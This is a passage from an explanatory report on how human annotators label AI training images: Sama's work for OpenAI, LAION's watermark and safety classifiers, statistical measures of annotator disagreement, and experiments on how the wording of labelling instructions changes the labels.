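The two sides disagree more sharply about the pace of work. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. A worker has just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. The difference matters for the labels as well as the workers, because someone with two minutes may not finish reading a passage, let alone compare it with the rules.

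Workers earned commission for accuracy and speed, and more senior staff called quality analysts checked their labels. This gave workers a financial reason to predict what the analyst would say. A company wants that from policy-trained annotators when the analyst reads the rules as the client intended, but if the analyst misreads a rule, the whole team may learn the same mistake.

In one document that Perrigo saw, an annotator labelling a story about a rape whose victim later appears to respond willingly asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document contains no reply, so her label would have depended on her own judgement, although the policy was supposed to settle such questions.

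In February 2022, Sama began a brief pilot project for OpenAI to collect sexual and violent images, and it delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed the images by OpenAI's internal codes. C4 meant child sexual abuse, C3 included rape and bestiality, and V3 meant graphic detail of death, violence or serious injury. OpenAI also confirmed receiving images under the codes C2, V2 and V1, so the numbers probably indicate severity.

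Under a graded policy like this, annotators must give more than a yes or no. A news photograph of a body under a sheet shows a death but no graphic detail, so it does not fit V3 as Perrigo describes it. The annotator must choose a lower code or none, and a developer must then decide which codes to filter out. Two companies could agree on the code for every image and still remove different images.

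Sama and OpenAI disputed the instructions for the pilot. Sama said its agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to some illegal categories after work had begun. OpenAI said it never meant to collect C4 images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it had not opened the images, so it could not confirm what they showed. Sama ended the pilot and also cancelled its text work for OpenAI. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the text labelling had left them mentally scarred.

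OpenAI would not say what the 1,400 images were for. It said in its defence that C4 content was not needed for its "pretraining filters", which suggests that the other images may have been needed for them. This does not establish a connection between Sama's staff and DALL·E 2, and the people who labelled DALL·E 2's training images have not been identified.

### LAION's watermark classifier

Watermarks looked easier to label, since a mark is either in the picture or not. Beaumont explains that LAION wanted to remove watermarked images because generators trained on them are liable to reproduce the marks. LAION assembled 90,000 training images, 45,222 with watermarks and 44,778 without.

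Most of the watermarked images used to train LAION's watermark classifier came from searches of LAION-400M for phrases such as "cat watermark" and "landscape watermark". For the half without watermarks, LAION took photographs from Open Images, a public dataset, and searched for images with ordinary text, such as slides and memes. LAION included the images with text to stop the classifier from treating all writing as a watermark.

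This kind of search is likely to return the most obvious examples first. A large logo repeated across a photograph will affect its CLIP embedding more than a faint name in the corner, so the training data probably contained too few faint marks. This would fit LAION's own impression of the finished classifier, which Beaumont describes as good at spotting obvious watermarks like those on stock-photo websites.

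When LAION tried to build a test set by hand, people disagreed about what counted as a watermark. Some included small transparent text at the bottom of a picture and others did not. Beaumont writes that it proved "almost impossible to draw a clear line", and LAION chose its final model by what he calls "consensual judgment". He doesn't say how many people took part or how often they disagreed. Schuhmann and colleagues present the criteria as two rows of sample pictures, one for each answer, so annotators have to work out the rule for any picture that resembles neither row.

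In *Watermark detection model*, robvanvolt (2022) asked on LAION's behalf how the team behind COYO, a dataset from the South Korean company Kakao Brain, had built its watermark detector. A team member replied that they had tried LAION's detector but found it unsuitable because the criteria for a watermark are "very vague". They still trained their own detector partly on LAION's labelled images, so it must have inherited some of LAION's idea of what counts as a watermark. They also used watermarked pictures from stock-photo sites and others from their own generator. The new detector did about 10 per cent better on every test set, which the team attributed to more data and a larger model.

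### What counts as a watermark

The definition of a watermark depends on the detector's purpose. The developer of JoyCaption, a program that writes captions for training image generators, wanted to label whatever users of those generators would not want in their pictures. The developer therefore counts logos, usernames, social media handles and artists' signatures as watermarks in *Wacky Misadventures in Detecting Watermarks*, including painters' signatures on physical canvases. If a website has added a black bar with its name to the bottom of a photograph, the whole bar is a watermark.

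In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether the people who put images online had signalled ownership. When they asked vision-language models to detect watermarks, they defined a watermark as a deliberate mark that asserts ownership, deters unauthorised use or shows authenticity. They added that it could be a link, a brand name or an author's name in a corner at the top or bottom.

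The artist's name in the bottom corner of a scanned watercolour counts as a watermark for JoyCaption's developer, and it fits the wording that Lee and colleagues used. A LAION annotator who had stock-photo logos in mind might have called the painting clean. If the artist had signed across the middle, JoyCaption's definition would still include the signature, but the part of Lee and colleagues' definition about corners would not. All these annotators can see the name, so paying closer attention would not make their labels agree.

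JoyCaption's developer also tried hiring annotators. On one platform, the first worker did excellent work and found watermarks the developer had missed, but quality fell when others joined. The developer then paid three freelancers to draw boxes around watermarks as a trial. All three were less accurate than a model the developer had already trained, which was right about 80 per cent of the time.

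This is one person's account of a few hundred images, and "accurate" here means agreeing with the developer. The freelancers may have been careless, or they may have had a narrower idea of a watermark. The first worker's success also shows that the developer's labels contained ordinary mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would take a controlled experiment.

### How well the watermark scores work

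Lee and colleagues checked LAION's scores by labelling 1,308 random images from LAION-5B themselves. They found watermarks in 176, or 13.45 per cent. At a cut-off of 0.5, the precision of LAION's classifier was 34.09 per cent (the share of flagged images that had a watermark) and its recall was 51.13 per cent (the share of watermarked images that it flagged). The counts behind these percentages are:

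Flagged and watermarked: 90

Flagged but clean: 174

Watermarked but not flagged: 86

Dropping every flagged image would remove 264 images, about two thirds of them clean (without a watermark). Of the 1,044 left, 86 (8.2 per cent) would have a watermark. The filter would reduce the share of watermarked images by about two fifths and remove 15 per cent of the clean ones.

LAION used a stricter cut-off of 0.8 to estimate how common watermarks were. Its estimate was 6.1 per cent for images with English captions and less for the rest, and Beaumont warned that the true figures might be lower. The hand count by Lee and colleagues is more than twice as high. The classifier could be missing many watermarks, or the hand count could have used a broader definition. Lee and colleagues don't report how many people labelled each image, or whether the labellers used the definition that Lee and colleagues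 wrote for the models. Relabelling the 1,308 images under LAION's narrower criteria would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions.

Test sets can also make detectors look better than they are. Lee and colleagues tested four other detectors on a public test set with equal numbers of watermarked and clean images, and then on 955 images that they had taken from CommonPool, another collection of web images, and labelled themselves. The precision of one detector, a fine-tuned version of the object-detection model YOLOv8, fell from 97 per cent on the public set to 43 per cent on the CommonPool images.

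Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. Only 11 per cent of the web images had watermarks, so there were many more clean images to raise false alarms. On the public test set the detector caught 95.9 per cent of watermarks and flagged about 2.5 per cent of clean images. With the same error rates on the web images, its precision would have been:

(0.111 × 0.959) / (0.111 × 0.959 + 0.889 × 0.025) ≈ 0.83

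The remaining fall, from 83 to 43 per cent, must come from the images themselves or from the way people labelled them. Lee and colleagues found that the detectors tended to treat any text in a picture as a watermark. The problem is hard to see from accuracy alone, because the most accurate of the four detectors scored 89.1 per cent on the web images, and a program that always answered "no" would have scored 88.9 per cent.

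### New filters and old labels

NVIDIA's data-curation software downloads LAION's safety classifier and applies it to new collections of images. Anyone who filters images with the classifier adopts the keywords that LAION's volunteers chose and the volunteers' decision to count "sexy" as unsafe, whether or not they know about these choices.

Other developers now give written criteria to a general vision-language model, as *Intern Lumina U2* does for aesthetic scores. Lee and colleagues gave their definition of a watermark to Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and it found 74 per cent of the watermarked images in their CommonPool sample. Of the images it flagged, 41 per cent had a watermark according to the researchers' labels. Some of the other 59 per cent were presumably mistakes about text, and some may have been images that two careful annotators would also have disagreed about.

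## Statistical methods for measuring bias in labels

LAION's volunteers disagreed about what counts as a watermark, but nobody published how often. A developer needs several people to label the same images independently to measure disagreement. But the share of images on which they agree can still mislead, because two people who answer at random will agree some of the time.

### Agreement beyond chance

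Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the disagreement among annotators with the disagreement to expect if their answers had nothing to do with the images:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of pairs of answers to the same image that differ. Dₑ is the share that would be expected to differ if the same answers were randomly reassigned to the images. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

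In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through a table of how two observers, Meg and Owen, sorted ten items into two categories. Suppose the items are images and the categories are "safe" and "unsafe". The table shows how many images received each combination of answers.

| | Owen answers "safe" | Owen answers "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Meg answers "safe" | 5 | 3 |
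| Meg answers "unsafe" | 1 | 1 |

They disagree on four images out of ten, so Dₒ is 0.40. Of their 20 answers, 14 are "safe" and 6 are "unsafe", and two answers drawn at random from the 20 would differ with this probability:

Dₑ = 2 × (14/20) × (6/19) ≈ 0.442

α = 1 − 0.40/0.442 ≈ 0.095

Meg and Owen agree on 60 per cent of the images, which is little better than chance. The gap between raw agreement and agreement beyond chance is wider for rare labels, such as those for extreme violence. If two annotators each flag a different image in a set of 100, they agree on 98 per cent of the images, but alpha is slightly below zero.

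For scores on a scale, Krippendorff's alpha uses the squared difference between two answers, so a disagreement between 6 and 7 counts much less than one between 2 and 10. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers use the values 1 to 5 and mostly differ by one step. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as category names and 0.85 if they are treated as numbers.

Journals often expect a reliability score of at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) argue in *Cross-replication Reliability* that this is unreasonable for subjective tasks, and cite scores of 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of whether online comments are toxic. They also warn that unusually high agreement can mean that annotators colluded or followed instructions that oversimplify the task.

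A low alpha has at least three possible causes, which alpha alone cannot separate: annotators may be careless, the image or question may be ambiguous, or people may hold different views. For example, a large pool of annotators might call half of all images unsafe. They might all hold the same view but have an 11 per cent chance of mislabelling any image. Or they might make no mistakes but belong to two equal groups that give opposite answers to 40 per cent of the images. In both cases, about 20 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same image differ, and alpha is about 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.6. Better-paid or more careful annotators would raise alpha in the first case but not in the second.

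Ambiguity and differences of view can also be hard to tell apart. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, asked annotators in three countries whether the label "bird" applied to a drawing. Most of the Americans said yes, three of the five Canadians said no, and all the Indian annotators chose "unsure". The question was unclear about whether a drawing of a bird counts, and people in different places may have decided this differently. *Just a strange pic* (2025), on image safety, likewise attributes disagreement partly to annotators' social experience and reasoning.

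### Agreement within and between groups

If a group of annotators has a view of its own, its members should agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turn this idea into a ratio, the group association index (GAI):

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The numerator of the index can be Krippendorff's alpha for the group's own answers. The denominator is a similar measure that compares only pairs with one annotator from inside the group and one from outside. In the imaginary pool with two opposed groups, agreement is 1 within each group and 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.2 between them, so the index is 5. In the pool where everyone makes random mistakes, the index is about 1 however the researcher divides the annotators.

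An index above 1 means that a group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders. If they agree less, the index is below 1, which suggests that the group contains subgroups with different views. Prabhakaran and colleagues found both patterns when 104 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. White men's agreement was 0.218 with each other and 0.173 with everyone else, for an index of 1.26. Asian women had an index of 0.54. Each of these groups had only nine members, so one or two unusual people could have changed its index substantially.

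Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce such a value. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators, keeping each person's answers together, and recompute the statistic. After many shuffles, they count how often a random group produces a value as extreme as the real one. Ordinary tests treat every answer as independent, which is wrong when one person has given 350 of them.

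A researcher who tests 20 groups with no real differences should expect one to pass the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also report which results remain significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among significant results. After the correction, the index for white men was still significant, but the index for Asian women was not.

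A group can have a significant index above 1 just because its members are more careful, even if they see images the same way as everyone else. Suppose everyone holds the same view, but group A mislabels 5 per cent of images at random and everyone else mislabels 20 per cent. If half of the images are unsafe, agreement is 0.81 within group A and 0.54 between A and the rest, so A's index is 1.5. With enough annotators, a permutation test would correctly find this significant, because the groups do differ in care.

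In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used the index on safety ratings of generated images, for which overall agreement was 0.24. When agreement is that low, the index is a ratio of two small numbers, and modest errors in either can change it substantially. The index also doesn't show whether a cohesive group flags more or fewer images than others.

### Separating the annotator from the group

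Regression can estimate both the size and the direction of a difference. A simple model of one annotator's score for one image is:

score = μ + image + annotator + β × group + γ × wording + error

Here μ is the overall average. The image term is how far above or below that average people generally rate this image, and the annotator term is how generously this annotator tends to rate. "Group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, so β is the gap in points between members' and non-members' ratings. "Wording" is 1 for ratings made under a second set of instructions, so γ is the effect of changing the instructions. For yes-or-no labels, the same terms predict the log-odds of a yes.

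The annotator term is easy to leave out, and leaving it out can create a group effect from nothing. Suppose that two groups of ten people rate the same 500 images. People's generosity varies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the remaining scatter in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.2. A model without the annotator term treats the 10,000 ratings as independent and gives the gap between the groups a standard error of about 0.03. The true standard error is:

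√[2 × (0.8²/10 + 1.2²/5,000)] ≈ 0.36

A gap of 0.3 points would then look like ten standard errors when it is less than one. Two or three generous raters in one group could easily produce a gap that size. Rating another 5,000 images would barely reduce the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from having only ten people per group.

Parrish and colleagues analysed 10,668 image-label pairs using a model with terms for both the annotator and the image. The model fit significantly better when they added the annotators' country, the label or the type of task. But the Canadian pool had only five people, who gave tens of thousands of ratings, so the data reflect those five people much more than Canadians in general.

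They also estimated how much of the variation each factor alone could explain after removing differences between individual annotators. The task explained 7.9 per cent, the label 5.7 per cent and the country 1.0 per cent. Each annotator belonged to one country and did one task, so removing individual differences first may also have removed part of the effects of country and task, which could make the 1.0 per cent for country too low.

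A single β assumes that the group differs from others by the same amount on every image. But a group might score portraits higher and abstract paintings lower, and β could then be zero even though the group's labels would teach a classifier a strong preference. Adding an interaction between group and image type captures these differences. Parrish and colleagues found that a model with interactions fitted better than one with only separate effects, so the influence of country and task depended partly on the label.

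### Reweighting to a target population

Once a developer knows how the groups differ, the labels can be adjusted to represent a different population. Each annotator gets a weight equal to the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. In the earlier example, group A gave a photograph 6.9 and group B gave it 5.7, and the pool was 80 per cent A. If the target population is evenly split, the weights are:

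Group A: 0.5/0.8 = 0.625

Group B: 0.5/0.2 = 2.5

The weighted average is 6.30 instead of 6.66, which is what an evenly split pool would have given.

Reweighting makes the labels less precise. If five people rate an image and only one is from group B, that person's rating makes up half of the label. The effective number of ratings is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each rating. With these weights, five ratings are equivalent to 3.2, and 200 are equivalent to 128. When a group has few ratings of each image, a developer can use a regression to estimate the group's score from its ratings of similar images, and weight the estimates instead.

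Weights cannot represent people who are missing from the annotator pool. They also depend on annotators resembling the other members of their group. For example, women who joined a photography contest site in 2005 may rate pictures more like the men on the site than like other women. Developers also need to know who the annotators were, so they cannot weight the labels in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, because nobody surveyed its volunteers.

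### Inferring a hidden true label

Another family of methods assumes that every image has a true label that nobody observes, and estimates how reliable each annotator is from the answers alone. The best-known model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each annotator a table of error rates. For a safety label, the table holds the probability that the annotator flags a safe image and the probability that they miss an unsafe one.

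*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two steps that the fitting procedure repeats. The procedure usually starts from the majority labels.

1. Treat the current estimates of the true labels as correct, and calculate each annotator's error rates and how common each label is.
2. Treat those rates as correct, and recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every image. The probability of label k is proportional to how common k is, multiplied by the probability that each annotator would give the answer they gave if k were true.

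The steps alternate until the estimates settle. The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose two annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time call an image unsafe, and a third who is right 90 per cent of the time calls it safe. If safe and unsafe images are equally common, the odds that the image is safe are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4 to 1.

The full model needs L(L − 1) numbers per annotator for L categories, or 20 for the five categories of LAION's safety classifier. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets and describes simpler versions, the simplest of which uses a single accuracy figure per annotator. GLAD, a later model, also accounts for some images being harder to label than others. In GLAD, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's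 ability (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) and β is how easy the image is.

These models work well when annotators' mistakes are independent. If most annotators share a bias, the fitted model will treat their biased labels as correct. Suppose ten people label 100 images under a policy with an exception for nudity in art. Fifty images are plainly harmless, 30 are pornographic and 20 are nude paintings. Seven annotators overlook the exception and flag the paintings, while three apply it correctly.

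| | Error rate under the policy | Error rate in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven who flag the paintings | Flag 20 of 70 safe images (29%) | 0% |
| Three who do not | 0% | Miss 20 of 50 unsafe images (40%) |

The procedure starts with the paintings marked unsafe, estimates that the seven annotators in the majority are never wrong, and then assigns their answers a higher probability. Running it for longer or using a better search would not help, because the votes are more probable under the majority's reading of the policy than under the correct one. The three careful annotators now have a low estimated accuracy, so their "safe" votes count for less on every other image. According to *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025), researchers have used this kind of estimation partly to disregard unreliable annotators, which here would mean discarding the only people who followed the policy.

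Annotators often make the same mistakes, even on simple questions. In *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, Chu, Ma and Wang (2020) looked at LabelMe, a set of scene photographs with known correct categories. They found that 61 per cent of annotators had labelled a street as "inside city" and 44 per cent had labelled open country as forest.

Their solution keeps a table of errors for each annotator and adds one that all annotators share. For each answer, a small neural network uses the image and the annotator to estimate which table applies. A classifier trained this way correctly labelled 87.1 per cent of the LabelMe test images, compared with 85.3 per cent for the best rival method and 79.8 per cent for training on majority votes. On images of open country, it was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the best rival.

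Chu and colleagues could measure the improvement because they had correct labels to compare with. With the nude paintings, a developer couldn't tell from the votes alone that the seven are wrong, and would need some images labelled by someone who knows the policy. For matters of taste, the assumption of a hidden true label is doubtful, and a model that treats unusual taste as error will push the labels further towards the majority's taste.

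### What a majority vote does to a difference

Majority voting doesn't rate the annotators, but it can widen a gap between two pools. Suppose that members of group A flag a certain kind of image with probability 0.3 and members of group B with probability 0.7. A panel of five flags an image when at least three members do. For a panel drawn from group A, the probability is:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

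Suppose 30% of annotators in group A and 70% in group B would apply a label to an image. If a panel of five decides by majority vote, the probability that the image gets the label is 0.16 for a panel from group A and 0.84 for a panel from group B. Voting has widened the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 67. With panels of 25, the probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.98. Averaging the answers instead would give 0.3 and 0.7 on average, for any panel size.

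Mixed panels under-represent the smaller group. When a panel has four members from group A and one from group B, the average probability that a member flags the image is 38 per cent, but the panel flags it only 27 per cent of the time.

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) identify another problem in *Dealing with Disagreements*. When different panels judge similar items, their majority labels may contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. A classifier trained on those labels has to treat a stable difference between people as noise.

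### Relabelling the same images

The most direct way to test whether the choice of annotator pool affects the labels is to have a second pool label a sample of the same images under the same instructions. To test the wording, a researcher can divide one pool at random and give each half a different version of the instructions for the same images. The sample need not be large. If 20 per cent of labels change in a sample of 400 images, the standard error from the choice of images is 2 percentage points. Each pool still needs enough people, for the reason given in the regression example.

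Wong and colleagues developed a measure for such comparisons. Cross-replication reliability, or κₓ, has the same form as alpha, but every pair of answers takes one from each pool. It is low if the pools hold different views, and also if either pool is inconsistent. To remove the second effect, they divide by the agreement inside the two pools, X and Y:

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(agreement within X × agreement within Y)

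In the earlier case where group A was merely more careful, agreement was 0.81 within A, 0.36 among the others and 0.54 between the two groups. The normalised value is 0.54/√(0.81 × 0.36) = 1, which correctly indicates no difference of view, whereas the group association index was 1.5.

Wong and colleagues tried the method on four million judgements of facial expressions in videos. Raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur judged the same videos on the same platform, using the same form. The table shows three of the comparisons.

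| Emotion | Cities compared | Agreement within each city | Agreement between cities | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Raters in both cities found awe hard to identify, but their average judgements were fairly similar between cities. For contentment, raters agreed reasonably well within each city but not at all between the two. A developer who had hired only in Kuala Lumpur would have seen an agreement of 0.64 and had no reason to suspect a problem. The comparison can't show whether raters in the two cities read the faces differently or understood the word "contentment" differently.

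Parrish and colleagues also had images labelled twice, but they changed several things between the two rounds. In the first task, 19 people said whether a label applied to an image. In the second, 14 people said whether a machine's answer was correct, and the researchers converted these responses into a yes or no about the label. They classed each image-label pair as a clear "yes" or "no" if at least 66 per cent of annotators agreed, and as ambiguous otherwise. Of the 8,326 pairs in both tasks, 35.8 per cent changed category from the first task to the second.

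The second task had different wording, different annotators, none of them Canadian, and written guidelines, so the change cannot be attributed to wording alone. Some of it must also be due to chance. If 70 per cent of all potential annotators would say yes to an image, a panel of 19 and a panel of 14 would put it in different categories about 47 per cent of the time, even if both panels answered the same question and came from the same population. Only 15 pairs went from a clear yes to a clear no or the reverse. Repeating the first task with a fresh panel would have shown how many changes to expect from sampling different people alone.

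### Training without a single label

A developer who finds real disagreement can also keep it in the training data. The simplest way is to train on the distribution of answers. If three of five people flag an image as unsafe, the classifier learns to output 0.6 instead of "unsafe". AVA's photographs have enough votes for this, but most pictures in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions have only one rating. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object in *Jury Learning* that the output shows only how many people would disagree, not who they are.

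Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels separately. A shared network reads the item, a separate final layer predicts each annotator's label, and the model then takes a majority vote of those predictions. They tested it on text rather than images. On 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, it matched the annotators' majority label better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found.) The spread of its predictions also tracked real disagreement more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty did, which could help developers decide which items to send to a human reviewer.

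The method needs many labels from each person. It did worse than the standard model on four of six emotions in a set of posts labelled by 82 people. After the researchers dropped the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a small minority of the volunteers gave most of the ratings, so a model of this kind would represent only them well.

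Gordon and colleagues let the developer choose which annotators' predicted answers to use. Their model learns to predict each annotator's answer for a new item from the item itself and the annotator's past answers and group. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict.

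When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to judge toxic comments, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The proportion of non-white people was 2.9 times as high in the juries as in the original dataset, and the proportion of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. A model predicted each juror's answers with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. However, the jurors' votes are still predictions, and they are least certain for groups with few members in the data, often the groups that a developer wants to add.

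Later studies of text differ on whether demographic information improves such predictions. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), the average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.87 points with the text alone and 0.88 when the model was also given the annotator's identity. It fell to 0.77 with demographic details and 0.69 with demographics and survey answers. Annotators in that dataset had labelled only about 20 items each, which may be why their identities did not help. But *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier language model whose predictions did not improve when it was fine-tuned on annotators' demographic descriptions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) uses annotators' labelling behaviour instead of demographics.

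*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits an interpretable model to each annotator's safety judgements to show which considerations that annotator seems to apply. On chatbot conversations, these models revealed differences in priorities between demographic groups that majority labels would have hidden.

Chu and colleagues compared several methods on LabelMe images, including one that trains a separate network for each annotator. It reached 82.1 per cent accuracy, better than majority voting but below their own method. That test had correct answers, so it could not show how well the approach preserves legitimate differences between annotators. Rastogi and colleagues published a dataset better suited to that purpose, because it keeps 637 people's individual safety ratings of generated images. However, each person rated only about 50 images, which is probably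 too few to train a separate layer per annotator. A model of these ratings would have to pool information across people, and its accuracy would depend on whether the people it grouped together judge images alike.

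## Experiments that change the labelling instructions

Balagopalan and colleagues compared questions about facts with questions about rules in an experiment with 3,373 people in the United States and Canada. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay.

### Describing an image or applying a rule

The researchers collected 2,000 items for each of four settings and invented a rule for each, such as a dress code. An item broke the rule if it had any of three features. One group of annotators said whether each feature was present, without ever seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if an annotator answered yes to any of the three. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Twenty people labelled each item under each set of instructions.

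In all four settings, the annotators who only described features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same labels. The last column of the table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations from factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (images) | High skin exposure; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
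| School meals (images) | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in flats (images) | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
| Forum comments (text) | Negative remarks about personal characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

The gap was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of individual meals but only 3.5 per cent of comments. It was significant for 63 per cent of the meals whose features people already disagreed about.

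Part of the gap could arise because a yes to any one of three features makes an item a violation, so errors accumulate. If annotators wrongly say yes to each absent feature 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, then 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent of harmless items will count as violations. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the annotators who only described features also said yes more often to 11 of the 12 individual features.

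The people applying the rule also knew more about the situation, which matters because "high skin exposure" may mean something different in an office. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore told a third group what the descriptions were for, without showing them the rule. This group's labels still differed significantly from those of the people who applied the rule. For meals and dogs, the extra context made no significant difference. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, rather than whether it broke the rule, also made no significant difference.

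The researchers suggest that people give an item the benefit of the doubt when they judge it against a rule, because wrongly saying that it breaks the rule seems worse than wrongly describing it. They did not test this explanation.

The researchers trained image classifiers on each kind of label and checked them against the judgements of people who had applied the rule. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Across the settings, the loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data.

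If the same pattern holds for safety labels, a developer who asks "Is there blood in this picture?" and removes every image that gets a yes will discard more images than people applying a policy on gore would. The size of the effect may differ, because Balagopalan and colleagues chose items that arguably had at least one of the features, and an ordinary collection contains many more clear cases. They also recruited participants for the different instructions in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random, though the gap remained after they controlled for age and gender.

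### Inviting views or imposing one

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask annotators for their own views, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply one view that the developer has written down. Developers need the first kind to study opinion and the second to train a model that enforces a policy. They argue that a dataset collected without a clear choice between the two neither records the range of opinion properly nor reflects one standard consistently.

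In their experiment on text, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table gives the average agreement between annotators and Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
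| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking about criteria and supplying a definition did not increase agreement among annotators. Those given the short definition also tended to disagree about the same posts as annotators who gave their personal feelings, so they were probably relying on their own views too. A developer who adds a one-line definition to a safety question may therefore think annotators are applying a policy when they are mostly giving opinions.

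### Asking for quality or for preference

Annotators usually have no detailed policy to apply when they make the choices that train reward models. Mannering and colleagues tested whether changing a few words in the instructions affects these choices. Such an effect could help explain why the model trained on ImageRewardDB had a weaker preference for attractive faces.

The researchers recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference", and then rated the attractiveness of every face from 0 to 100. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of real people.

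The main test used only these photographs. Both were real, so someone judging fidelity had little reason to prefer one to the other. For each ranking, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one. They then averaged the differences for each participant, so that each person counted once. Under both wordings, participants favoured the faces they found more attractive (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference). The tendency was stronger when the instruction asked for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028).

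The evidence for a bias towards attractive faces is fairly strong, but the evidence that the wording changes it is weaker. All three tests were one-sided, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the wording's effect would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Mannering and colleagues had a reason to predict the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible. Still, with 47 people divided between two wordings, a few unusual participants could have decided the result.

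Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so putting a face first may have led them to rate it as more attractive. The photographs of attractive faces may also have had better lighting, which participants could reasonably count as quality.

### A simulated leaderboard

A p-value does not say how much the wording matters in practice. The study's simulation of a leaderboard gives some idea. Public leaderboards for image generators ask users to choose between two pictures and turn the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If one side leads by d points, its expected chance of winning the next comparison is

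1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Mannering and colleagues treated real photographs and AI-generated faces as two competing generators. One version used the less attractive photographs (average attractiveness rating 34.1) and the more attractive AI faces (67.9). The other used the more attractive photographs (63.5) and the less attractive AI faces (53.7). They then ran 10,000 simulations of each version, feeding in the participants' real choices in random order. The table shows the average leads and the expected chance of winning that each lead implies.

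| Instruction | Lead of attractive AI faces over less attractive photographs | Lead of attractive photographs over less attractive AI faces |
|---|---|---|
| "Image fidelity/quality" | 117 points (66%) | −3 points (50%) |
| "Aesthetic preference" | 131 points (68%) | 24 points (53%) |

Changing the wording moved the expected chance of winning by about two to four percentage points, much less than changing which faces competed. A few points could still reverse the order of two generators on a close leaderboard, as they did for the photographs in the last column.

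Mannering and colleagues chose the pairs to show that a leaderboard could be distorted, and they warn that the simulation does not measure how distorted any existing leaderboard is. The two versions are also hard to compare, because the gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first as in the second.

### Longer text or example pictures

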